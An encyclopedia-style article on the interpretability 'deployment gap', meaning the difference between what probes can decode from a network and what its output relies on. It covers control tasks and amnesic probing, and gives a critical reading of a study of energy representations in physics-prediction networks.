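# The deployment gap: when a neural network represents a concept or law but does not rely on it

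## What it means for a network to represent a quantity and to rely on it

The deployment gap is the difference between what researchers can read out of a neural network's internal activity and what the network's own computation relies on. It is a topic in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks have learned and how they produce their outputs. In a typical case, a network learns to predict how a pendulum swings without being given energy values during training, yet a simple formula applied to the network's internal numbers gives the pendulum's energy almost exactly. The formula shows only that the energy can be recovered from those numbers, though many readers also conclude that the network has discovered energy and uses it to predict. Testing whether the prediction depends on the energy takes a separate experiment.

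The term "deployment gap" comes from *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026), which uses it for a single score, γ, in networks that predict physical motion. "Deployment" here means the network's use of a quantity while computing its output, not the release of a product. More broadly, a network has a deployment gap when researchers can recover a quantity from it but its output does not depend on that quantity.

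### Reading a quantity out, and changing it

A network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers an internal layer produces for a given input are that layer's activations, written $h$ below. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity $z$ from $h$ without changing the network. If the probe predicts $z$ well on inputs it was not trained on, $z$ is decodable from $h$.

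For a continuous quantity, the usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the probe's predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For a yes-or-no property, many studies report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

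An intervention changes the activations $h$ partway through the computation and then runs the later layers on the result. Let $u$ be a direction of length one in activation space, such as one found by a linear probe. Ablation removes the part of $h$ along $u$, giving $h-(u\cdot h)\,u$. Researchers also ablate whole components of a network. Interchange replaces the part of $h$ along $u$ with the corresponding part from another input, the donor, whose activations are $h^*$. This gives $h+(u\cdot h^*-u\cdot h)\,u$. Steering adds a chosen amount of $u$, giving $h+\alpha u$, to push the network's behaviour one way.

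A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being given a particular quantity to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to give each direction a human-readable meaning, and call it a feature if they succeed.

A network relies on a quantity if changing the quantity inside the network changes the output in the way the quantity's meaning predicts. A large enough change in a random direction also spoils the output, so an effect on the output doesn't by itself show reliance. Careful studies therefore run the same intervention along random directions for comparison.

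### Three claims and a toy network

"The network has learned the law" can mean that the activations contain the relevant information, that the output depends on that information, or that the output depends on it in the right way wherever the law holds, including on inputs unlike the training data. People easily confuse these meanings, so a small example is useful.

Suppose a network's hidden state is $(x_1, x_2)$, two independent numbers, and its output is $3x_1$. A linear probe with weights $(0, 1)$ recovers $x_2$ with R² = 1. Suppose one input has hidden state $(2, 5)$, so its output is 6, and a second input, the donor, has hidden state $(-1, 9)$. Replacing the first input's $x_2$ with the donor's gives $(2, 9)$, and the output is still 6. No other donor's $x_2$ would change it, and neither would ablating or steering $x_2$. Replacing $x_1$ instead gives $(-1, 5)$ and an output of −3, a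 change of −9, which is three times the change in $x_1$.

In general, if the output is $v\cdot h$ for weights $v$, then moving $h$ a distance $\delta$ along $u$ changes the output by $\delta\,(v\cdot u)$. Here $v$ is $(3, 0)$ and $u$ is $(0, 1)$, so $v\cdot u$ is zero. The probe was trained using only $h$ and $z$, so a perfect probe score is compatible with any $v$. The later layers of real networks are nonlinear, so the formula is only approximate there, but the probe's training still doesn't use those layers.

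Suppose the law is "output equals $3x_1$" for every $x_1$, but the network computes three times the smaller of $x_1$ and 10. If all the test inputs have $x_1$ below 10, every interchange gives the result the law predicts. But at $x_1 = 20$ the network outputs 30 where the law gives 60, and replacing 15 with 20 doesn't change the output. So the output does depend on $x_1$, as the experimenter concluded, but the network does not have the law.

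Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives a less artificial example. One method labels individual units of an image network by matching the image regions that activate them with regions labelled by a separate program. It found an "airplane" unit in a network trained to recognise scenes such as hangars and airfields. Räz writes that where people see a plane, the unit may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. In ordinary photographs, the two descriptions pick out much the same pixels. Most test sets lack the unusual images, such as one of a striped pipe, that are needed to tell which description fits the unit.

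A linear probe can also miss a quantity that the network relies on, because the quantity may be present in a form the probe can't express. Suppose two hidden units are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the later layers multiply them. The output depends entirely on the product, but the product is uncorrelated with each unit, so a linear probe for it gets R² = 0.

### Why unused information stays in a network

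Much of the information that a network represents but does not rely on is input it never discarded. Training rewards a network for its output, and in the toy network, keeping $x_2$ does not affect the output because $x_2$ has weight zero. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make the most general version of this argument for language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a sentence can add information about the sentence's properties. If no two sentences produce the same internal vectors, no information is lost either. A language model's vectors then hold exactly as much information about grammar, for example, as the sentence itself. Training can, however, change how easily a simple probe extracts that information.

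An untrained network also preserves its inputs. If a layer multiplies an input of $n$ numbers by a matrix of random weights with at least $n$ rows, then with probability one a linear probe can recover every input number exactly. Nonlinear layers make the recovery less perfect, but several studies reviewed in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) trained probes on randomised networks and still decoded a significant amount. Belinkov recommends such baselines because a probe score on a trained network means little without the score on a random one.

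Correlation can also make a probe succeed on a quantity that the network does not represent. Suppose the hidden state encodes $x_1$ but not $x_2$, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 in the data. A probe for $x_2$ can then get R² = 0.81 by rescaling $x_1$, and the researcher reports that the network encodes $x_2$. Such correlations are common in the world. For example, large objects tend to be heavy, and past-tense verbs tend to end in "-ed".

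A network may hold several copies of the same quantity, and the later layers may use one copy while the probe finds another. If an intervention changes only one copy, the network can still use the others, so the measured effect can understate how much the network relies on the quantity. Liao and Cao treat their measured effects as lower bounds for this reason.

### From control tasks to amnesic probing

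Probing took its present form in the mid-2010s, mostly in work on language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the boom in probing to 2016–2019 and says it produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. Some early researchers took success with a linear probe as a sign that the network used the property, and worried only that a more complex probe might pick up things the network did not use. The toy network is a counterexample to the first assumption, because the simplest possible probe finds the property even though the network does not use it.

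The first widely noticed doubts concerned the probe itself, which might, with enough capacity, learn the task from its own training labels regardless of what the activations contain in usable form. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They used the language model ELMo and part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as one of 45 types, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

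A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer had nearly the same accuracy on real tags, 97.2% and 97.3%. On random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the other 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, which learned random tags almost as well as real ones. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

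Pimentel and colleagues objected that extracting a property and learning to predict it are the same thing in terms of information, so researchers should always use the best probe they can get. They are right about how much information a representation contains, but that amount is a poor guide to anything else, since by their own theorem the original sentence contains just as much. Control tasks have stayed in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a given internal state from a language model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still outperformed this control, by an average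 AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

High selectivity rules out one trivial explanation of a probe's success, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the quantity. The probe for $x_2$ in the toy network would have high selectivity even though the network doesn't use $x_2$.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied whether networks use a property by building tasks in which it could not help. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. From a large dataset, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They then probed the trained network for tense on past- and present-tense sentences, where guessing gives 50%. In one typical architecture, the probe scored 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on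 the same amount of ordinary, mixed-tense data.

Much of that information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When the researchers started the same architecture from random word vectors, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above 50%, and was again about equal whether or not tense varied in the training data. In a last experiment, they used strings of letters where only the first letter mattered to the task, and inserted an irrelevant "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less information about the "c" but did the main task equally well, which is consistent with spare capacity being part of the reason networks keep information they don't need.

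These experiments establish that a network can encode a property that was useless for its training task. They don't quite show that the finished network's output doesn't depend on the property, because nobody changed the property inside the network to see whether the output changed.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, relies on a property when it predicts a word. The method removes the property from BERT's last layer, before the step that predicts the word. It trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the altered activations. If accuracy drops more than it does after deleting the same number of random directions, the deleted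 directions mattered to the prediction.

The table gives their results for words that BERT could see in the input. Its accuracy on these was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
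| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.53 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

The last two rows matter most. A probe finds phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting the boundary information raises word accuracy by a fraction of a point. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowers word accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowers it by fewer than 5.

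The top row is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at this layer, and the random deletion did nearly as much damage. In a repair test, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained the final step. This brought accuracy close to the old level or above it for the other properties, but only to 73.78% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the deletion had also removed other information.

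The researchers conclude that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance, and report almost no rank correlation between the two (8.5 on a scale to 100, with a p-value of 0.871). With six properties, the test could have detected only a very strong correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence than the statistic. But that evidence comes from one layer, and the researchers suggest that BERT may process phrase structure in earlier layers. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, deleting the end-of-phrase directions did lower accuracy, from 57.71% to 56.19%, compared with 57.27% for random directions. Whether a network relies on a quantity therefore depends on the layer and the task.

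Belinkov's review drew these lines of work together. Its central complaint is that researchers train the network and the probe in two separate steps, so the network's original task has dropped out of the picture by the time the probe gets its score. He also reports a result on the other side. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) nudged a language model's activations in the direction that a probe for singular and plural preferred, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. So probes do sometimes find what a network uses. Nobody can tell from the probe score when that is so, and Belinkov's advice to anyone interested in use is to intervene. (Interventions have failures of their own, as later work on object counts in image models found.)

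### Whether carrying information is enough

Philosophers were debating what makes a state a representation long before anyone probed a neural network. On an information-based account, a state represents something if it carries information about it, the way smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes this tradition, which owes much to Fred Dretske, and connects it with probes, since a successful probe is direct evidence that activations carry information. On a use-based account, such as J. Harding's in *Operationalising representation in natural language processing* (2023), the system must also use the information to perform its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses her criteria at length.

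The best argument for the use requirement is that carrying information is too easy a condition to meet. The random layer described above carries all the information in its input, so if that were enough, it would represent everything that can be computed from that input. An untrained network would then count as representing energy. Harding's own reason for the requirement is that saying a system represents something should help explain why it succeeds, and saying it misrepresents something should help explain why it fails. In the toy network, the value of $x_2$ explains neither success nor failure.

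Dretske's version of the information account also has trouble explaining misrepresentation. He held that a state carries the information that it is raining only if it is raining. If a state's content is always information it carries, the state can never be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that looser notions of information avoid this problem. A probe's R² relies on one of these looser notions, since a correlation allows for error.

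An argument for the information-based account is that information is a fact about the activations alone and does not change with the task, just as a thermometer indicates the temperature even in an empty room. Under Harding's criteria, a network can represent a quantity for one task and not for another. If the toy network is given a second output, $5x_2$, then by these criteria it represents $x_2$ for the new output but still not for the old one, although the hidden state has not changed. *Representation in large language models* considers this a real disadvantage because a verdict that holds for a single task explains less than a general one would. It also rejects Harding's use of misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.

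Some of the disagreement is about the word "representation". Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes a functional sense, in which a representation is an internal mechanism with identifiable effects on behaviour, from a relational one, in which a model represents its target by resembling or corresponding to it. He thinks researchers confuse the two. In his view, the evidence did not justify a general belief that a network's units, layers and weights stand for individual aspects of the world. Since he wrote in March 2023, SAEs have produced features from models with billions of parameters, a development Barez and colleagues date to mid-2024. The label on such a feature is still a claim that it corresponds to something, and does not show how the feature affects the output.

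The use requirement seems right for explaining a network's behaviour. It ties claims to a task, but that drawback seems acceptable because the experiments do so anyway. When someone outside the network reads the activations, it doesn't matter whether the network's later layers use the same information. For example, an engineer who wants an alarm to sound when signs of danger appear in the activations needs the information to be present and the probe to keep working on new inputs.

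## Energy in networks that predict physical motion

Physical motion is a good subject for testing reliance because physicists know exactly what information a prediction needs. Liao and Cao's July 2026 preprint covers about a hundred small networks that they trained on simulated systems such as pendulums and orbits, plus one large model that another group trained on fluid flow. Each system has a conserved quantity, or invariant, such as total energy, that stays constant as the system moves. Liao and Cao report that a linear probe can recover these quantities from the activations almost perfectly, but that the networks' predictions do not depend on them.

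The first finding holds for most of the systems. The second is plausible, but the measurements support it less well than a reader would think from the published numbers.

### What a pendulum's next state depends on

The state of a pendulum is its angle θ from the vertical, in radians, and its angular velocity ω. For a pendulum of unit mass and length, θ changes at the rate ω, and ω changes at the rate −g sin θ, where g is 9.81. The energy is

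$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 - g\cos\theta.$$

Suppose θ = 0.5 and ω = 1, and the network has to predict the state 0.02 seconds later. To a first approximation, the new angle is 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.52 and the new angular velocity is 1 − 0.02 × 9.81 × sin 0.5 ≈ 0.906. A finer calculation gives 0.519 and 0.904. Neither calculation uses H, which is −8.109 before and after the step.

Knowing H alone would also not be enough to predict the next state. If the pendulum passes the same angle at the same speed in the other direction, so that ω = −1, its energy is again −8.109, but its next angle is 0.479. Energy is redundant for this task because θ and ω already determine the next state. Liao and Cao give this as the reason for their result.

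A network could still use the energy by first computing the next angle θ′ and then calculating the speed from conservation of energy, as √(2(H + g cos θ′)), which again gives 0.904. This method is unnecessary because the energy is redundant, but only an experiment can show whether a given network uses it.

A probe can find the energy because a hidden layer computes many nonlinear functions of θ and ω, and some weighted sum of them comes close to ½ω² − g cos θ. When Liao and Cao reduced a pendulum network to two internal numbers, those numbers held the state, and the probe's R² for energy fell to about 0.003.

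### The interchange test

Liao and Cao's procedure has four steps.

1. Fit a linear probe for the quantity φ by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Use the hidden layer where the probe scores best on held-out data. If the probe's weights are $w$, its direction is $u = w/\lVert w\rVert$.
2. Draw two states at random, a target and a donor, and replace the part of the target's activations along $u$ with the donor's.
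3. Run the rest of the network. Record Δg, the change in some output g, and Δφ, the donor's true value of φ minus the target's.
4. Repeat for many pairs and compute the transfer correlation, τ = corr(Δg, Δφ).

τ is close to 1 if the output follows the transplanted value and close to 0 if the output doesn't respond. Liao and Cao also report the slope β of Δg against Δφ, which measures the size of the effect.

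They compute τ for two different outputs. The next-state readout is the network's own prediction, projected onto what they call the "invariant-sensitive output coordinate". The invariant readout is a small extra network, or head, that they train to output φ from the frozen activations. The score they name the deployment gap is the difference:

$$\gamma = \tau(\text{invariant readout}) - \tau(\text{next-state readout}).$$

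Two controls check that the procedure doesn't create effects by itself. One fits the probe to randomly shuffled values of φ, and the other replaces $u$ with a random direction. Both should give values near zero.

The small networks have fewer than 100,000 parameters each. Most are plain feed-forward networks, but Liao and Cao also trained recurrent networks and transformers, which take a sequence of states as input rather than a single state.

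| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, invariant readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, feed-forward network | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Pendulum, recurrent network | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.70 |
| Electrical circuit (coil and capacitor) | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
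| Wave on a 32-point grid | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.04 | +0.35 |
| Two bodies on a spring | Linear momentum | 0.98 | −1.02 | not given |
| Wave on a 32-point grid | Linear momentum | 0.99 | −0.71 | not given |

For the feed-forward pendulum network, γ is 0.97 − (−0.01) = 0.98. In every row except the last two, the next-state τ is within 0.04 of zero.

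The range of systems is a little narrower than it looks. The central-force particle and the Kepler orbit obey the same inverse-square law. (Liao and Cao describe the Kepler system as chaotic, but two bodies under inverse-square gravity are a textbook example of regular motion, with closed ellipses for bound orbits.)

The wave-energy row has a more serious problem. In an appendix, Liao and Cao report R² = 0.13 for energy in the wave network that predicts the next state. The 0.99 comes from a separate network that they trained to output the energy. A linear probe can barely find energy in the predicting network, so it is not an example of a network that encodes energy without using it. They present the low figure as a separate finding that a network need not even represent what its task doesn't require. That is reasonable, but it leaves one fewer system showing the main effect.

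### What the added head shows

The contrast between −0.01 and +0.97 is the most striking thing in the results, and much of it comes from how Liao and Cao built the second readout. Suppose the head is linear and ends up with the same weights as the probe, so that its output is $w\cdot h$ plus a constant. Moving the activations from $h$ towards the donor's $h^*$ along $u$ then changes the head's output by

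$$(w\cdot u)\,(u\cdot h^* - u\cdot h) = w\cdot h^* - w\cdot h,$$

which is the probe's value for the donor minus its value for the target. If the probe is perfect, this equals Δφ and τ is exactly 1. The result would be the same for any network whose activations allow a perfect probe, including an untrained one.

A real head can have different weights from the probe, and values such as +0.31 for the circuit suggest that some do. But Liao and Cao train both to recover the same quantity from the same activations, and they report that the heads fit φ with an R² of at least 0.99. A high τ for the head therefore confirms that the information is available along $u$ to a readout trained for it. This is a useful check that the intervention moves the energy signal, but it isn't evidence that the original network would use energy under other circumstances.

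Testing the preprint's title claim, that the objective determines whether a network uses a quantity, requires a different experiment. Adding a head changes neither the original network nor its training objective. Retraining the whole network to output energy changes the objective, but it can also change the activations, as the two wave networks illustrate. Liao and Cao describe both kinds of experiment, and the wave row suggests that their table mixes them. Their claim that the same direction in the same representation becomes relevant once the objective rewards it can only apply to the frozen networks with added heads.

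The size of the head's effect also depends heavily on the estimator. For significance tests, Liao and Cao used what they call a conservative version. It gives the pendulum's invariant readout a τ of +0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28), compared with +0.97 from the main estimator. For the central force, it gives +0.73, compared with +1.00. Both conservative values are still clearly above zero, with a p-value of 0.0033, the lowest that 300 random shuffles can produce. But a test that can give +0.17 for a readout designed to output energy is not very sensitive, which makes a value near zero from the next-state readout less informative.

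Another experiment showed the same thing in pendulum networks of different widths, with energy as the target output. τ rose from +0.36 at 4 units to +0.70 at 16, then fell to +0.19 at 64, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98 from 16 units upwards. The wider networks still produced the energy, but the intervention had become worse at changing it.

### What a transfer correlation near zero can hide

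A correlation measures whether two changes go up and down together. This makes it an awkward way to relate energy to motion, because more energy at a given angle means the pendulum is moving faster but doesn't determine its direction.

Suppose a network relies completely on energy by the route described earlier, finding the next angle and then computing the speed from H. In the state θ = 0.5, ω = 1, replacing its energy with a donor's energy that is higher by 1 raises the predicted angular velocity from 0.904 to 1.679, a change of +0.77. When the pendulum swings the other way, with θ = 0.5 and ω = −1, the same increase in energy moves the prediction from −1.092 to −1.787, a change of −0.69. Across a data set with equal numbers of swings in each direction, these changes largely cancel out, so τ is near zero even though the network relies completely on energy.

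This objection applies if the pendulum's "invariant-sensitive output coordinate" is its angular velocity, which is the natural reading because the network outputs only θ and ω. The slope β would cancel in the same way. The energy of the predicted next state, ½ω′² − g cos θ′, would be a better readout. If the network relied on energy, this value would follow the donor's energy whichever way the pendulum was swinging.

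The correlation has the opposite weakness when the later layers are linear. With a perfect probe and a linear output $v\cdot h$, Δg is an exact multiple of Δφ. Unless that multiple is zero, τ is +1 or −1, however small the multiple is. A τ, whether large or small, is therefore hard to interpret without β.

### Quantities entangled with the output

Liao and Cao noticed that the next-state result depends on the algebraic form of the quantity, and they turned this into a rule. A quantity is output-entangled if it is a linear function of the network's outputs, possibly plus a constant, and output-separated otherwise. In a network that predicts velocities, total momentum is output-entangled because it is the sum of each object's mass times its velocity. Energy is output-separated because it involves the square of velocity.

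For an output-entangled quantity, the probe's direction overlaps with the weights that produce the output, so moving the activations along it shifts the prediction mechanically. Liao and Cao treat the resulting τ as a confound rather than as evidence that the network uses the quantity. On the spring, they report a τ of −1.02 for linear momentum and −0.05 for energy.

The first of these numbers can't be a correlation, because correlations lie between −1 and +1. It may be a slope that was entered in the wrong column. Elsewhere the preprint reports a τ of −0.69 for the same quantity on the same spring. The sign is also puzzling, because raising the total momentum should raise the predicted velocities.

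The rule is sensible, but it weakens the main result. If a quantity is output-entangled, a large next-state τ counts as a confound. If it is output-separated, τ is near zero, and Liao and Cao interpret this as lack of use. They write that the next-state result tracks the algebraic relation to the output "and nothing else". If so, the test could not have shown that any of these networks used energy to predict the next state. They explain the zeros by saying that energy has no linear part in the output, but this would also be true of the hypothetical network above that computes its speed from H.

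Liao and Cao present one further experiment as decisive. They kept the spring system and its momentum P but replaced the output with a head trained to produce asinh(P), which is close to P for small values and flattens out for large ones (asinh(1) is 0.88 and asinh(10) is 3.0). The reported τ went from −1.02 to +0.60. They conclude that the algebra must be responsible because it was the only thing that had changed.

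But the output also changed from the next state of two bodies to a function of P alone. Any head that correctly outputs asinh(P) must depend on P, just as a head trained to output energy must depend on energy. A fair comparison would be with a head trained to output P itself, because the two targets would then differ only in algebraic form. The table doesn't include that case, and the asinh(P) result comes from three training runs.

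### Poseidon-B

The small networks could be unrepresentative, so Liao and Cao repeated the test on Poseidon-B, a model with 158 million parameters. Herde, Raonić and colleagues introduced this family of models in *POSEIDON* (2024) as general-purpose predictors for physical equations. Given a snapshot of a fluid and a length of time, the model predicts the fluid's state after that time. Its pretraining data consisted of 77,840 simulated flows of six kinds, each sampled at 11 moments. Any earlier moment in a flow can serve as the input for any later one, which gave about 5.1 million training examples.

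Liao and Cao used 512 simulated flows of one of those six kinds. They call these trajectories "real" to distinguish them from velocity fields that they assembled artificially for another test. At the model's deepest encoder layer, a linear probe recovered kinetic energy with R² = 0.92. Interchange along the probe's direction gave τ = +0.06 for the model's own prediction and +0.85 for a head trained on the same frozen activations.

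The +0.85 is built in, like the pendulum's +0.97. The +0.06 can be explained by Poseidon's U-shaped design, regardless of whether the model uses kinetic energy. An encoder compresses the snapshot in stages and a decoder expands it again. As Herde and colleagues describe, extra connections join encoder and decoder layers that work at the same scale. These connections carry information around the deepest layer, so an intervention on that layer doesn't alter the information they carry, and the decoder can still draw on the original flow.

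The comparison between layers is more informative. Liao and Cao used the artificial velocity fields to compare kinetic energy with a linear quantity, the total of one velocity component over the whole field. Close to the output, the linear quantity had a slope of +0.1582 and kinetic energy a slope of +0.0002, about 800 times smaller, as the rule about algebra predicts. At the deepest encoder layer, both slopes were close to zero, which the simple form of the rule does not predict. Liao and Cao explain that the nonlinear decoder lies between that layer and the output, so the quantity is no longer linearly related to the output. This makes sense, but it means that whether a quantity is output-entangled depends on the layer as well as the formula.

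### Redundant copies

Liao and Cao's main reply to doubts about their estimates is that the network holds redundant copies, which makes their positive values of τ lower bounds. In the four systems where they measured this, the rest of the network restored between 76% and 99.9% of what an interchange had changed within one step.

That is fair for the positive values, but the argument also applies to the zeros, because changing one copy of the energy information could leave a next-state prediction intact even if the prediction depends on energy. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that equally accurate probes can pick out different directions, so the direction a probe finds may not be the one the model uses.

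Liao and Cao have a partial answer to this. On the pendulum, they repeated the interchange at two layers and with subspaces of 1, 5 and 16 dimensions, which should capture more of the copies. In every case, the effect on the next state was about the same as for random subspaces. This is the best evidence in the preprint that the next-state networks don't use energy, but it has limits. If the slopes cancel between left and right swings, they will cancel in 16 dimensions too. And in a layer with only 16 units, swapping a 16-dimensional subspace replaces the entire state, so the comparison with a random subspace is informative only in wider networks.

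They also trained a sparse autoencoder on a 16-unit pendulum network. One of the autoencoder's dictionary items had an absolute correlation of 0.84 with energy, and removing it disturbed the energy output about seven times as much as removing a random item. But this network was trained to output energy, so the result concerns a network that had to produce energy anyway.

The pendulum networks probably don't compute energy as a step in predicting the next state. The main reasons to think so are that they don't need it to make the prediction, and that energy can be decoded from a generic hidden layer even if the network doesn't compute it. The interchange results are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with the networks using energy a fair amount.

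### Two other tests on oscillating systems

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) comes closest to an independent test. The model, DreamerV3, learns to predict video and received only 64-by-64-pixel videos of a swinging pendulum. Bao searched for a function of the activations that stayed nearly constant within each video but differed between videos. This search, unlike training a probe on energy, used no energy values. Bao then compared the function with the true energy and found correlations of 0.967 to 0.975 in three trained models.

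He then ran the same search on six untrained models and got correlations from 0.170 to 0.908, with four of the six above 0.7. Neither of Liao and Cao's two controls is an untrained network, the baseline Belinkov recommends. On a pendulum without friction, energy is essentially the only quantity that stays fixed within a video and varies between videos, so any network that preserves the state will contain something that looks like energy. Training made the result more consistent across models, but only slightly stronger than in the best untrained model.

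When DreamerV3 predicts many frames ahead without seeing new ones, the energy-like quantity drifts. Bao corrected this at every step by adjusting the activations to bring the quantity back towards its starting value. Over 50 steps, this lowered the prediction error by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. Holding a random function constant instead usually raised the error, with a median increase of 53.9%. In two of the models, none of 20 random functions did better than the energy-like one. In the third, three did, and the best reduced the error by 21.9%. Bao says he doesn't know why. He fitted the energy-like function and tested the correction on the same 52 videos, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

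Liao and Cao's zeros may not conflict with this, because their test covers a single step of 0.02 seconds. In Bao's models, a moderate displacement of the activations grew to 2.8 times its original size over 40 steps, so an effect too small to notice in one step can matter over fifty. Bao's result shows that energy errors contribute to the model's mistakes over longer periods, at least in two of the three models. It does not establish that the model uses its representation of energy when predicting, and the drift suggests that the model conserves energy poorly.

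If redundancy explains why a network leaves energy unused, then a physical quantity that the prediction does need should give a different result. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied such a case. They trained 25 small transformers to predict a mass on a spring from its earlier positions and velocities. The spring's natural frequency ω₀ and the time step Δt varied from one sequence to the next, so the current position x and velocity v were not enough. For a spring without friction, the next state is

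$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega_0\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega_0}\sin\omega_0\Delta t \\ -\omega_0\sin\omega_0\Delta t & \cos\omega_0\Delta t\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network has to infer this matrix, or something equivalent, from the earlier points. Kantamneni and colleagues probed for the matrix and for the intermediate quantities of two other standard numerical methods. They could decode all three, with best R² values of 0.84 for the matrix and 0.66 and 0.67 for the others.

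They then replaced hidden states with reconstructions made from each candidate quantity alone. The matrix worked best by about a factor of ten, and 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than always guessing the average. When they altered Δt in the matrix before the reconstruction, the predictions changed to suit the new time step. They also built artificial hidden states from the matrix alone, and probes for the other two methods scored about as well on these as on real hidden states. So the other methods' quantities were probably decodable only because they are related to the matrix.

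Beating the average is a weak test, and the evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. In a simpler warm-up task, where transformers had to infer the slope w in y = wx, setting w to 0.5 worked fully in only 4 of 25 networks and partly in another 5. But the spring result fits the redundancy explanation well, because networks trained on next-state prediction still relied on a physical quantity that the task required.

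### Shortcuts and failure on new data

Whether a network relies on a quantity it encodes matters most in practice when the data change. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), following earlier work, defines a shortcut as a feature that gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data shift. In a well-known example, a network meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans.

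Liao and Cao compared twelve models on a task with a shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant invariant with R² = 1.00 in all twelve, so its score did not distinguish between them. Six models had a γ of about −0.13 and an out-of-distribution accuracy of 0.14. The other six had a γ of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Across all twelve, γ correlated with accuracy at r = +0.97.

The data consist of two tight clusters, and a line through two such clusters always fits well, so the high correlation does not show that γ forecasts accuracy precisely. A binary label for each model's cluster would correlate with accuracy about as strongly. The experiment does show that γ separated the two groups. With six models in each, an unrelated score would place all of one group above all of the other only once in 924 tries, so the separation is unlikely to be luck. It is still unknown whether γ can rank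 models that rely partly on a shortcut and partly on the real quantity, as many practical models presumably do.

Liao and Cao also interpret γ inconsistently. For the pendulum, they take a large positive γ to mean that the network encodes energy without using it, because the network's own prediction has a τ near zero. For the twelve models, they take the same result to mean that a model does use the invariant. The two readings are compatible only if the "invariant readout" in the shortcut task is the model's own answer rather than an added head. Anyone using the method should report the two values of τ separately and state which belongs to the network's own output.

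Earlier work on image classifiers more firmly supports the link between unused features and failure. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used a data set of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. This accuracy was 73.8% when the background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures, and 38.4% when it matched in all of them.

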